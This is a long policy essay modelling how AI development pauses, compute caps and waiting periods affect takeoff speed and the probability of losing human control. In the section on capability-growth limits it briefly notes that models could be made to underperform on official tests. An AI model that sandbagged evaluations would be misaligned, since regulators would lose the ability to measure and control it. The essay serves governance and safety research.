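The dispute depends heavily on how long an agreement would last. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, notes that the plan's own analysis gives the deal a 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. The individual authors give the plan only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Astral Codex Ten cites arms control as the closest precedent. The treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons lasted for decades before the last one expired in 2026, while the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years.

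A co-author separately estimates the risk at 35 to 40 percent within the first five years, split about equally between collapse and serious impairment. Together, the two estimates imply that about three-quarters of the ten-year risk comes in the first five years. A typical failure would then release less compute than Davidson's 10,000-fold figure. At the plan's growth rates, the compute stock at the start of 2035 would be about 1,000 times its 2030 level. That would make a takeoff 32 times as fast at an elasticity of 0.5 and 125 times as fast under the fivefold rule. If the deal were impaired rather than ended, some restrictions might also survive and slow the rebound.

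The fullest reply to the dry-tinder objection comes from a co-author who largely accepts it. This co-author agrees that extra compute could make a failed slowdown more dangerous than no slowdown, and therefore considers it essential to prepare to destroy that compute. But the co-author thinks what researchers achieve during the slowdown matters more than how long it lasts. Five years with strong AI assistants, good access to the right kind of models and plenty of compute for safer methods might reduce the danger more than ten years with only weak models.

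The co-author puts the chance of a covert project overtaking the deal, or being on course to, at about 20 percent, and uses a colleague's estimate of about 50 percent for breakdown or serious decline within ten years. The co-author also gives the chance of a great future under three policies:

| Policy | Chance of a great future |
|---|---|
| A ten-year slowdown that follows Plan A and is well run | 95% |
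| A crude ten-year slowdown, with harsh compute caps and no exceptions for safety research | 50% |
| No slowdown | 20% |

The percentages in the table are the co-author's personal judgments, and the 50 percent chance of breakdown is the colleague's. Plan A's 95 percent chance of a great future assumes that events follow the story, in which the deal survives. If both kinds of slowdown have an even chance of lasting, and a failed one leaves the world as badly off as no slowdown, Plan A's chance falls to about 58 percent and the crude slowdown's to 35 percent. Even if every failure of Plan A ended in disaster because of the extra chips, its chance would be about 48 percent, still higher than the crude slowdown's.

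On these numbers, dry tinder alone doesn't justify preferring the crude caps. Anyone who prefers them to Plan A has to doubt the 95 percent figure, for instance because governments might approve unsafe models while trying to raise the ceiling. Nate Soares of MIRI has this kind of doubt. Zvi quotes him as expecting that people who use AI to help with safety work will reach wrong answers and press ahead, and as preferring a complete shutdown.

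The estimates are much less informative about Davidson's alternative, which would also be a well-run slowdown with room for safety research. If a deal has an even chance of lasting, extra compute improves the overall odds of a great future only if it raises them more when the deal holds than it lowers them when the deal fails. The co-author's estimates leave only five points to gain above 95 percent, but the alternative might fall well below 95 percent if weaker models made safety research much harder. The co-author also considers breakdown of the deal a bigger risk than covert projects, which favours limiting hardware. However, covert projects look manageable partly because Plan A builds so many legal chips.

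## Whether a later but faster takeoff is more dangerous

A pause followed by a rebound gives people more time before the most powerful AI arrives but less time with each model along the way. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on what people learn during the pause and how much of the danger comes from fast progress. AI Impacts asked how much better it is to have two years' worth of progress over two years than to have none for two years and then all of it at once.

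### Belrose's case against pausing

Nora Belrose argued in 2023 that delaying takeoff is not worth making it faster. According to *AI pause will likely backfire*, safety research depends on a feedback loop in which researchers watch how a model behaves, choose a correction and see whether it works. A pause would confine them to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose thought developers could already align those models fairly well, so researchers would have little left to learn from them.

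Belrose cites the period before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when safety researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked on theory, philosophical arguments and toy problems, and Belrose thinks most of that work did little good and some of it misled the field. A pause would bring those conditions back, and plausible but false ideas could become accepted wisdom because nobody could test them.

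A rebound after a pause could be dangerous because it could make takeoff faster. In a slow takeoff, each system is only a little stronger than the last, so developers can use well-tested AIs to help align the next ones. In a fast takeoff, they may get only one chance to get alignment right. Belrose attributes almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment to fast takeoffs, and thinks takeoff will be slow unless somebody interferes.

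A pause would interfere because chips would keep improving. Belrose assumed their performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, which gives a 16-fold gain in ten years and a 256-fold gain in twenty. That rate is about 32 percent a year, close to Epoch AI's newer figure. Lifting the pause gradually would only partly help, since the hardware developers could legally use would still grow faster than it would have without a pause. Belrose also doubted that governments would manage a gradual exit, because countries outside the pause would be catching up and the pressure to end it quickly would grow.

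*We're not ready*, a post about pausing and responsible scaling, describes a similar danger. Governments might ban large training runs but allow better algorithms and more hardware. The ban could fail because of a loophole, or because people felt that its supporters had "cried wolf". Progress might then be much faster than it would have been without the ban, and the international race more intense.

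### The first-order reply

A pause directly delays AI progress, and the rebound is a side effect of that delay. In *Against "argument from overhang risk"*, RobertM points out that anyone who calls a pause harmful because of overhang is claiming that the side effect outweighs the delay itself. That sometimes happens, but RobertM thinks people should presume otherwise until somebody has examined the details.

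RobertM compares two worlds over ten time steps. In the first, AI gains one point of capability at each step. In the second, a pause holds AI at zero until the ninth step, and it then gains all ten points at once. The second world looks worse only under assumptions that people rarely state. The danger has to begin near ten points, rather than at two or seven. Progress has to catch up completely after the pause, which RobertM doubts, partly because a pause would weaken demand for chips. And what researchers learn from safe models has to carry over to dangerous ones, because otherwise the extra time with intermediate models doesn't help.

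Both sides' arguments are weaker if the last assumption is wrong. If lessons from today's models don't carry over to later ones, a rebound does little harm, but researchers also gain little from studying today's models during a pause.

RobertM's presumption is reasonable, but it can't settle the matter, which requires estimating both effects. Belrose starts from the opposite presumption, that people who want a moratorium bear the burden of proof.

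### If safety research achieves nothing

Gan's model of the takeoff period can do this. It measures danger as a hazard, the chance per month of an irreversible loss of human control. Hazards add up over time, and a total of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H). Following the AI Futures Project's worked example, Gan sets the probability for a full-speed takeoff at 75 percent, which corresponds to a total hazard of 1.386. At any moment,

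monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × speed] × e^(−S)

Here h is the state hazard per month of using a model of capability F, and k is the step hazard per unit of capability gained. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both hazards. In the main scenario, state and step hazards each contribute half of the total. Three-quarters of the total comes in the upper half of the rise in capability, which a company at full speed completes in about three months.

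A pause is hardest to justify if safety research never achieves anything, so that S stays at zero. The pause then gives no protection and can only change how long the company spends at each level of capability.

Suppose the company pauses for 12 months at the very start. Its weakest model has a state hazard of only 0.00235 a month, so the pause adds 0.028 to the total hazard. The company's compute quadruples during the pause. By the pause formula, it then passes through every later level faster than it would have without the pause, and the shorter time with each dangerous model removes 0.201 from the total. The total step hazard is unchanged because the company still passes through the same levels. Overall, the hazard falls by 0.173 and the probability of catastrophe falls by 4.7 points, from 75 to about 70 percent.

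In this case the pause helps only because of the rebound. If compute didn't grow, the pause would add 0.028 with no later reduction to offset it. A permanent limit on research has no rebound. In one of Gan's examples, such a limit raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points when safety research is useless, because the company spends longer with every model.

The later a pause starts, the more dangerous the model the company has during it. A pause that starts at month 12.8, when the company is about a third of the way up the capability scale, adds as much hazard as it removes, and any later pause raises the risk. If the full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months instead of 18, this break-even point is month 30, and an immediate pause lowers the risk by only 2.3 percentage points.

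The benefit also depends on state hazard rising steeply with capability. If every model were equally dangerous to have in use, the risk would depend only on how long the takeoff lasts. A year's pause lengthens the takeoff by about five months, so it would increase the risk.

### If speed itself is dangerous

Gan's comparison assumes that step hazard is proportional to speed. A company that climbs twice as fast has twice the step hazard each month but for half as many months, so the total is the same. Gan credits Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2026 working paper, *Existential Risk and Growth*, with the warning that hazard might rise more than proportionally with speed. That could happen if hurried developers tested each model less, or made each one a bigger jump from the last one they understood.

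Adding a squared term is the simplest way to represent this:

monthly step hazard = k × speed + q × speed²

Crossing a small stretch of capability takes (size of stretch ÷ speed) months, so the step hazard of the stretch is

(k + q × speed) × size of stretch

Over a given stretch of progress, the part of step hazard proportional to speed adds the same amount at any speed, but the part proportional to speed squared adds more as speed rises. Suppose state hazard and step hazard each add 0.02 at normal speed, for a total of 0.04. At twice the speed, the stretch takes half as long, so state hazard adds only 0.01. If step hazard is proportional to speed, it still adds 0.02, and the total falls to 0.03. If step hazard is proportional to speed squared, it adds 0.04, and the total rises to 0.05.

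The table applies this to the whole climb, again assuming that safety research has no effect. The last column extends Gan's calculation by assuming that all the step hazard comes from the squared term, scaled to keep the full-speed probability at 75 percent. The rows for months 6, 12 and 15 also apply Gan's equations and are not in the paper.

| Month when a 12-month pause starts | Hazard added while waiting | State hazard saved afterwards | Change in probability, step hazard proportional to speed | Change in probability, squared term only |
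|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.028 | 0.201 | −4.7 points | +2.7 points |
| 6 | 0.062 | 0.242 | −4.9 points | +4.6 points |
| 12 | 0.212 | 0.267 | −1.4 points | +8.5 points |
| 15 | 0.616 | 0.246 | +7.7 points | +14.2 points |

With the squared term, an immediate pause raises the risk overall, because it avoids 0.201 of state hazard but the rebound afterward adds 0.287 of step hazard. An immediate pause still lowers the risk if the squared term supplies less than about 60 percent of the full-speed step hazard.

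Nobody has measured how step hazard depends on speed, so if safety research is useless, we don't know whether a later but faster takeoff raises or lowers the risk. However, the hazard in the squared term comes from how fast the company resumes, not from the pause itself. A company that resumed at its original pace would add no step hazard, and one that resumed more slowly would have less than if it had never paused.

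### If safety research works

Most people who want a pause expect safety research to reduce the risk. In Gan's main scenario, a month of safety research at the company's usual 5 percent of compute removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Nobody has measured the real rate. Gan chose this one to reproduce an AI Futures Project judgment that requiring companies to show their models are safe would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent.

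During a pause, the company can move its capability-research compute into safety. This raises safety's share of compute from 5 to 55 percent, but because of diminishing returns the company learns only 2.16 times as fast.

| Twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| No pause | 75% |
| Safety research works, and the company resumes at its original pace | 15% |
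| Safety research works, and progress rebounds | 20% |
| The same, with all step hazard from the squared term | 24% |
| Safety research works during the climb but not during the pause, and progress rebounds | 87% |

Gan reports the 15 percent figure, and 20 percent for a pause that starts at month 1.5 and is followed by a rebound. Starting that pause at month 0 gives almost the same result. The last two rows follow from the equations but are not in the paper.

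The third row supports RobertM. The rebound shortens the climb from 18 months to about 11, which removes nearly seven months of ordinary safety research and raises the probability of catastrophe by about five points. The year of concentrated research before the rebound lowers it by about 60 points. Even if speed is as dangerous as the squared term implies, the second-order effect offsets only a small part of the first-order one.

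The last row puts numbers on Belrose's argument. If researchers learn nothing during the pause and a good deal while capabilities advance, the rebound shortens the time in which they learn, and the pause doesn't make up for it. The pause then raises the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 87 percent, so Belrose is right that a pause can backfire in this way.

Whether a pause increases the danger depends on how much safety research gets done during it. Under Gan's equations, if the hazard of each step is proportional to the speed of progress, an immediate pause breaks even when a month of it adds about 37 percent as much safety knowledge as an ordinary month of AI progress. If a company moves its research compute into safety, the extra effort is enough for the pause to break even with safety methods about a sixth as effective as usual.

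Belrose would object that researchers learn far more per month near the end of the takeoff than at the start. Suppose safety research becomes ten times as productive over the takeoff. Research during the pause then has to yield roughly three-quarters of what ordinary research yields at the start of the takeoff, or about a third with the extra compute taken into account. This requirement is stricter but still not severe, because a company that stops developing stronger models keeps the one it has, and there is no obvious reason for research on that model to suddenly become much less effective.

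Belrose's history is weak evidence that safety research would stall during a pause, because researchers had no general-purpose models before 2020, whereas a pause at the start of Gan's takeoff would leave them with an AI that fully automates software engineering. Researchers could still run out of useful things to try on a fixed model, and this becomes more likely the longer the pause lasts. Regulation could also stall their work. Belrose expected governments to require approval for safety projects that might also improve capabilities. Most of the benefit in Gan's scenario comes from an additional year of research, so a pause that obstructed research would lose much of its benefit.

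### Pausing early or late

An extra month of safety research is more useful early in the rise in AI capability than late, if researchers would learn as much at either point and the lessons stay useful. The lessons then apply to more of the rise, and the model that the company holds in the meantime is less dangerous. In Gan's scenario, an extra month at the start, at the usual safety effort, removes 0.117 of total hazard. The benefit shrinks the later the month is added, and after month 15.9 an extra month adds hazard. With the research compute moved to safety, an extra month at the start removes 0.255, and one added after month 16.7 adds hazard.

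Researchers might have reasons to wait for stronger models, in which they may find problems that weaker ones don't have, and which may do much of the research themselves. Lessons from weak models may also stop applying to strong ones. Gan tests both possibilities for a company that pauses for 12 months and then resumes at its original pace.

| Productivity of safety research at the top, compared with the bottom | Knowledge that survives the whole climb | Best month to start the pause | Gain over starting at once |
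|---|---|---|---|
| The same | All | 0 | None |
| The same | Half | 2.1 | 0.03 points |
| Three times | All | 0 | None |
| Three times | Half | 9.2 | 3.1 points |

More productive research doesn't by itself justify waiting. Capability rises so slowly during the first year that research gets only a little more productive, and by the time research has improved a lot, little of the rise in capability is left to protect. Waiting helps noticeably only if early lessons also fade, and then the gain is about three points. With a 36-month takeoff, the gain in that case is about six points, and the best time to start is month 26.1.

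A government that is unsure about the timing therefore has reason to pause early rather than late. Pausing too soon loses a few points at most in these examples, but if the government pauses in the last two months of an 18-month takeoff, the danger of holding a nearly superhuman model for a year can outweigh the benefit of everything researchers learn. A late pause also makes the final stretch faster because of the rebound.

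"Early" here means early in the takeoff. A pause long before that is different because, as RobertM notes, an n-year pause directly buys time only if superintelligence would otherwise have arrived within those n years. One reason to stop sooner, according to Joe Carlsmith, is that the spread of more capable AI may make engineered pandemics more likely during the pause.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that the best course in many cases is to move quickly to AGI and then pause briefly before deploying it fully. This seems at first to favour the late option, but it is close to pausing at the start of Gan's takeoff, when AI can already do much of the work of building its successors. Bostrom's pause also comes before full deployment, whereas Gan's company keeps its model in use. If a company could keep a powerful model securely contained, waiting would be less dangerous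 and a later pause would look better. How much better depends on whether the company can contain a model that its researchers study every day.

### The cost of waiting

Even a pause that makes AI safer does some harm if it delays large benefits. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. Most people alive today will die within a few decades, and a successful superintelligence might cure ageing. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 more years to live on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds. If the only choice were to build it now or never, building it would lengthen their expected lives unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97 percent.

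People can also delay advanced AI until it becomes safer. Bostrom finds that the best delay is then usually under ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. The best delay is longest when safety improves at an intermediate rate, because very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary and very slow progress gains too little safety to justify one.

These calculations count only the interests of people already alive. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he left an analysis aimed at minimizing existential risk for future work. The paper's abstract warns that a badly implemented pause could do more harm than good, and Gan reports that the paper lists a compute overhang as one way this can happen.

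*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) gives more weight to future generations and so supports a longer delay. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity.) About 0.75 percent of people die each year (60 million of 8 billion), much lower than the 2.5 percent that Bostrom's model implies. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent a year. On these figures, Carlsmith thinks another year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of misalignment by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. A reduction of that size seems easy to achieve each year for a few years, though perhaps not for decades.

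The same reasoning counts against very demanding conditions for ending a pause. If governments insisted on a formal proof of safety, they could keep waiting long after each extra year had begun to do more harm than good. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs AI risk against background risk in a similar way, and Binder was surprised by how easily it could be rational to accept a few percent of AI risk.

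Overhang reduces the number of people who would die during the delay. In Gan's main scenario, a one-year pause delays the end of the takeoff by only about five months. About 1.1 percent of people would die in that time at Bostrom's death rate, and about 0.3 percent at Carlsmith's. A pause that lowered the risk of catastrophe by 55 points would far outweigh these deaths. Even if the safety research were useless, the 4.7-point reduction in risk would still outweigh them, provided that the faster takeoff was not itself very dangerous.

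Whether to pause is a closer decision when the initial risk is lower. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 10 percent instead of 75, the same pause with useless safety research would lower it by about 1.2 points, barely enough to outweigh the deaths during the pause at Bostrom's death rate. With productive research and a rebound, the pause would still lower the probability by about eight points.

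Carlsmith names overhang as a possible harm, because a society might not have adapted to the AI progress that had built up, but worries more about other things, mainly that international restraint would concentrate power and that democracies would lose ground to authoritarian countries. Carlsmith also thinks it is misleading to picture restraint as one long pause that ends suddenly, with the race resuming unchanged. Instead, developers should have to meet safety standards at each new level of capability, and governments should adjust those standards if unapproved projects start to catch up. Under this system, a large overhang would build up only if developers failed to meet the standards for a long time or the system collapsed.

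Anton Leicht objects to halting AI mainly because a country might resume from a worse position. He has also counted the small size of the overhang as a good sign, and a pause that let chips pile up would enlarge it.

The objection about position is stronger than the one about overhang. The large safety gains in Gan's comparison depend on the company having no rivals. Belrose assumes that any realistic pause would leave some countries out. If the leading country stopped for a year and a rival did not, the rival could reach the frontier about when the pause ended. The year of safety research would then protect people from the rival's models only if the rival used the findings.

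## Caps designed to limit the rebound

Under Plan A, countries would deal with stored compute by threatening to destroy it. A less drastic approach is to limit how much of it goes back into research after a pause. Another is to slow research without stopping it, so that less compute builds up.

### Resuming at the old pace

Gan shows that a company can avoid a rebound after a pause, even if it has many more chips, by giving research a smaller share of its compute than before.

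Suppose compute grows at the rate G and a company at full speed gives research a share x₀. After u months of development, its research compute is

x₀ × K₀e^(Gu)

A company that starts T months late has more compute by the time it reaches the same stage. If it gives research a share x, the two companies' research compute is equal when

x × K₀e^(G(T+u)) = x₀ × K₀e^(Gu)

which gives

x = x₀e^(−GT)

The stage u cancels, so the same fixed share works at every stage. In Gan's model, research speed depends only on research compute and the company's best model. The delayed company therefore passes every milestone exactly T months after its original date, and at the original speed. Gan calls this the replay identity. In the main scenario, compute quadruples every year and research normally gets half of it, so after a one-year delay research gets one eighth.

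Regulators could set this share without knowing the research elasticity or how much AI speeds up AI research, because both affect the original climb and the repeat in the same way. This is a considerable advantage because nobody has measured either for the takeoff period.

The drawback is that the rule has to stay in force after the pause ends, until the takeoff is over.

| Length of pause | Research share afterwards | Total time under restriction | Jump in research compute if the share returns to half | Jump in research speed |
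|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 25% | 24 months | 2× | 1.4× |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 30 months | 4× | 2× |
| 24 months | 3.1% | 42 months | 16× | 4× |
| 36 months | 0.8% | 54 months | 64× | 8× |

After a three-year pause, a company would have to keep research below 1 percent of its compute for another year and a half, while the other 99 percent remained in the same data centres. If the rule lapsed a year into the repeat of a one-year delay, the company would finish the takeoff in 3.3 months instead of 6.

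Regulators would also have to set the share correctly. Suppose they choose one eighth because they expect compute to quadruple during the pause. If compute only doubles because weak demand has held back purchases, the right share is a quarter, and using one eighth lengthens the climb from 18 months to 22. If compute grows eightfold, the right share is one sixteenth, and using one eighth shortens the climb to about 14 months. It is therefore better to set the share when the pause ends, using the measured growth.

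Better methods are harder to correct for because, unlike chips, they can't be counted. If methods found during the pause doubled research productivity, the share would have to fall by another factor of four, to about 3 percent, to keep progress at its old pace.

Gan combines the replay with safety research in a policy called learn-then-replay. The company puts all its compute into safety research for a year. It then repeats the full-speed climb with one eighth of its compute and uses the rest for more safety research. This lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent, even if safety research is only 69 percent as productive as in the main scenario. But customers get nothing until month 30, so they lose 13 percent of the value of five years of service.

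A company without customers for two and a half years would struggle to pay for the chips the replay needs. A milder version, with seven and a half months of learning, looks more practical. If safety research is as productive as in the main scenario, that is enough to keep monthly risk under Gan's limit, and customers lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year value. Research would then need about 21 percent of compute during the replay.

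### Raising the research share in stages

Few governments would limit a company's research to one eighth of its compute for 18 months, so a compromise is to let the research share rise gradually. The table applies Gan's equation to a twelve-month pause at the start of the takeoff, followed by different ways of returning the share from one eighth to one half. In the gradual cases, the share grows by the same percentage each month.

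| How the research share returns to half | Development after the pause (months) | Time from capability 0.5 to 1 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| At once | 11.2 | 2.1 |
| Over 12 months | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| Over 36 months | 16.0 | 2.4 |
| It stays at one eighth | 18.0 | 2.9 |

Phasing out the restriction over one year postpones the end of the takeoff by about two months compared with lifting it suddenly, but makes the last and most dangerous stretch slightly shorter. The company reaches that stretch later, with more chips, just as the restriction is disappearing. A three-year phase-out does better because the takeoff ends before the restriction does, while research still has less than a quarter of the company's compute. Regulators who want the last stretch to be slow should tie the phase-out to capability or make it last well beyond the expected end of the takeoff.

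Lifland and colleagues propose a sequence of this kind for the United States. The first step is a pause, as a stopgap until rules for resuming training are ready. One possible second step is to require companies to use at least 70 percent of their compute to serve customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for capability research. The government would adjust these minimums as it measured capabilities, ideally keeping some tests private so that companies could not train for them.

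That 5 percent is strict. By the replay identity, it would repeat the full-speed climb in Gan's scenario after a pause of about 20 months. After a one-year pause, research would restart at about 63 percent of its original speed, so the minimums could be relaxed somewhat without causing a rebound.

Companies might relabel capability research as safety research to get around the minimums. To prevent this, Lifland and colleagues would require companies to publish nearly all the code and results from their safety compute. A company would then gain little from relabeling a valuable discovery, because its rivals could read about it.

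### Capping research at 15 percent of compute

Larsen and Dean propose starting with a cap instead of a pause. Companies would disclose how they use their compute and move most of it out of capability research.

For the disclosures, a company would log who ran each job on its chips, which chips the job used and how long it ran. It would convert the hours to a common unit, such as H100 hours, and use both AI and human reviewers to sort the jobs. Anything that improves capabilities would count as capability research, even if it also helped safety. So would customer conversations that the company later used for training. An independent auditor would check the results.

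Larsen and Dean give the example of a company that cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute. The share used to serve customers rises from 19 to 51 percent, and the shares for safety research and misuse monitoring also rise. The cap they model is slightly lower, at 15 percent.

Their estimate that a cap from January 2027 would gain a year is rough, and they say they are not very confident in any detail of the proposal. Arithmetic based on Gan's scenario gives a similar figure. If compute quadruples every year, 15 percent of it equals 64 percent of the compute available 12.6 months earlier, so the cap keeps research compute about a year behind. In Gan's equation, a permanent cap from the start of the takeoff delays its end by 9 months if the takeoff would otherwise have lasted 18 months, and by 11 months if it would have lasted 36.

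The estimate of a year is thus plausible, but it depends on the cap staying in place throughout the takeoff. In the earlier example, a cap of this size that lasted only the first year of the takeoff delayed the end by less than three months. Research compute also keeps growing under the cap, and after 12.6 months it exceeds what the company used before the cap.

The redirected chips could return to research within a day. A company that cut the share of its chips serving customers from 51 percent back to 19 would have to reduce its service by more than 60 percent. That might deter a company acting alone, but probably not one that saw a rival doing the same and expected to fall permanently behind otherwise.

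A company might also hide some of its chips or describe capability experiments as something else. Larsen and Dean present the disclosures partly as protection against this, and argue that nearly any form of pacing would benefit from them. The disclosures would help limit a rebound because auditors would know how many chips each company had moved to customers, and so how large a jump was possible. Larsen and Dean do not expect the extra year to be enough. They want governments to use it to set up a more durable agreement, such as Plan A or the one drafted at MIRI.

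### Restricting training, chips and research together

A cap on research compute still lets companies look for better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from MIRI, proposes restricting that search as well. It calls for a coalition led by the United States and China that would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, potentially for decades.

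The coalition would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would not. The upper limit is low, since training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 times that many operations and training Grok 4 took about 500 times as many. People could keep using current AI, so the limit would mainly affect new models.

These limits alone would not stop algorithmic research, since researchers could have developed two-thirds of the innovations on Barnett's list with runs too small for the coalition to monitor. The draft therefore prohibits research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, among other things, to detect such research.

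The coalition could also lower the thresholds to help counter threshold drift. If efficiency grew tenfold a year despite the research ban, the upper limit would have to fall to 10²¹ within three years, well below the level at which monitoring starts. Eventually, regulators would have to supervise a large number of very small runs. The ban could delay that point considerably by slowing efficiency gains. Changing the limits should be fairly quick at first, because only the United States and China would sit on the agreement's governing council.

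To enforce the limits, governments would locate existing AI chips, gather them in monitored facilities and track new ones as they left the factory. Monitoring would not stop the stock from growing, however. If factories kept supplying customers of existing models and the agreement then collapsed, both countries would have many more chips than they had at the start.

Unlike a limit on run size alone, a research ban would leave developers with fewer new methods to run on their chips when it ended. A successful ban would remove most of what algorithms added to the jump in the earlier three-year example. It would also scatter research teams, and retraining people takes longer than reassigning chips. The first large training run could still begin quickly if the data centres were intact.

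The most obvious way the agreement could fail is through training on hidden chips. Roughly a thousand H100s could complete a training run at the agreement's upper limit in a month, and 100,000 could match Grok 4's training run in size in about five months. Smugglers have probably already brought more than six times that much computing power into China. Many of those chips are probably in small groups and would have to be brought together for a large training run, but governments would still have to find most of them before the agreement offered much protection.

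Countries outside the agreement are another danger. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if the two countries agreed to pause without worldwide enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They accept that governments do not yet have the political will for their plan, and suggest building up to it in stages. They also warn that advances in AI could make the plan less effective, so a version that governments adopted in 2030 might need much lower limits than the 2025 draft.

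### Waiting periods for new models

In the United States, the proposals with more political support would slow the use of AI in AI research. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests legislating a waiting period. As Lifland quotes the proposal, a company that trained a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A government agency could make the wait much longer.

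A company that had to wait before using each new model for research could still buy chips, train models and do research with older ones. The overhang would mainly be a stronger research assistant that the company already has but isn't yet allowed to use. In Gan's scenario, a two-month wait delays the end of the takeoff by about two and a half months. Lifting the wait would speed up research by about 9 percent when capability is at 0.1 and by about 60 percent when it is at 0.75, because successive models differ much more late in the takeoff.

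The AI Futures Project's newer takeoff model gives somewhat longer delays. Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. This estimate generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that superintelligence would arrive about four months later. They explain that research continues at nearly the same speed because the company's best permitted model is only slightly behind its newest one.

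Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Gould and Bostock estimate that this would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly inadequate and supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days come to 12 weeks, far short of the year or two Amodei wanted to gain.

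*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes delaying the use of each new model but not the training of the next one, because delaying training would create an algorithmic overhang. A developer would file a digital fingerprint of each version with an auditor, then wait a fixed number of days before using that version for anything except safety tests. The wait would start at 10 days and could rise to 90.

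Lifland's estimates support that choice. If a company postponed a large pretraining run by six weeks but continued its research, dangerous capabilities would arrive only two or three days later, though Lifland thinks the true delay would be slightly longer. The company would recover nearly all of the lost time, presumably because it could keep improving its methods and use them in the postponed run. This result is modelled, not observed, but it shows that a short ban on training might achieve little if research continues.

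Amodei also wants governments to be able to block models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Such a block could last much longer than 90 days, and chips would accumulate during it as in an ordinary pause. A waiting period would not stop the company from using all of them once it satisfied the regulator.

### Limits on the growth of capabilities

The SAFE AI Act, a draft law in Congress, would let a regulator limit the speed of AI progress itself. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs (2026) announced the plan on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*. The three sponsors, two Democrats and one Republican, published a discussion draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

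*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would let CAISI, the government testing centre, require companies to set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to frontier models. A bound on inputs could be a compute cap like Larsen and Dean's. A bound on capability growth would apply whether progress came from chips, algorithms or better AI researchers, so it would cover the better methods that the replay rule can miss.

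If a regulator in Gan's scenario forbade any company to move faster than the full-speed average of one eighteenth of the climb per month, the limit would have no effect for about a year, because early progress is slower than that. It would then delay the end of the climb by nearly seven months, and the upper half would take nine months instead of less than three.

The company would need less and less research compute to stay at the limit. If the limit were removed when capability was at 0.75, progress would immediately become four times as fast, and if it were removed near the end of the takeoff, nine times as fast. Most of that increase is speed the company would have had at the same capability level without the limit, so the rebound is only about 1.2-fold at 0.75 and 1.5-fold near the end. People would still see progress speed up abruptly at the worst time.

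A limit on capability growth also requires a reliable measure of capability. Companies could have their models underperform on the official tests, and a model's average score can rise only slightly even as the model becomes much better at AI research. Limits on inputs are easier to audit. A regulator could make the input limit the main rule and use capability tests to decide when to tighten it.

As of 4 December 2026, the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of three serious bills on frontier AI and the first to address the pace of development directly. The other two are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model, and Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, which sets no binding federal safety standards.

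Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would begin 18 months after it became law, which is as long as the takeoff in Gan's scenario. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the growth limits could not apply before the middle of 2028. The Commerce Secretary's power to order emergency halts would start almost immediately, so a halt could end before any rule controlled how fast companies resumed. Letting the growth limits take effect as soon as an emergency halt ended would close that gap.

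### Comparing the designs

The table assumes each rule works as intended until it ends. The reversal times cover only moving chips and models back into research. A full training run would take months more.

| Design | What it holds back | What still accumulates | How fast companies could reverse it | How it is most likely to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, then replay | Capabilities at first, then any speed above the original pace | Chips and better methods | About a day | The rule ends before the takeoff does, or better methods make the research share too generous |
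| Pause, then phased release | Capabilities at first, then the research share | Chips and better methods, in amounts that shrink as the share rises | About a day | Governments hurry the schedule, or the release finishes during the most dangerous stretch |
| 15 percent cap on research compute | The share of compute for capability research | Chips that serve customers | About a day, with a large loss of service | Companies hide or mislabel research, or the cap ends early |
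| MIRI agreement | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Chips, if factories keep producing them | Days for monitored chips, much longer for research teams | Hidden chips, countries outside the agreement, or methods that need very little compute |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Research use of the newest model | One stronger model, plus ordinary growth in chips | At once | The wait is too short to matter, or companies dispute which models it covers |
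| Bound on capability growth | The speed of progress from any source | Chips, methods and research ability that the company cannot fully use | About a day | Companies game the tests, or the bound collapses late in the takeoff |
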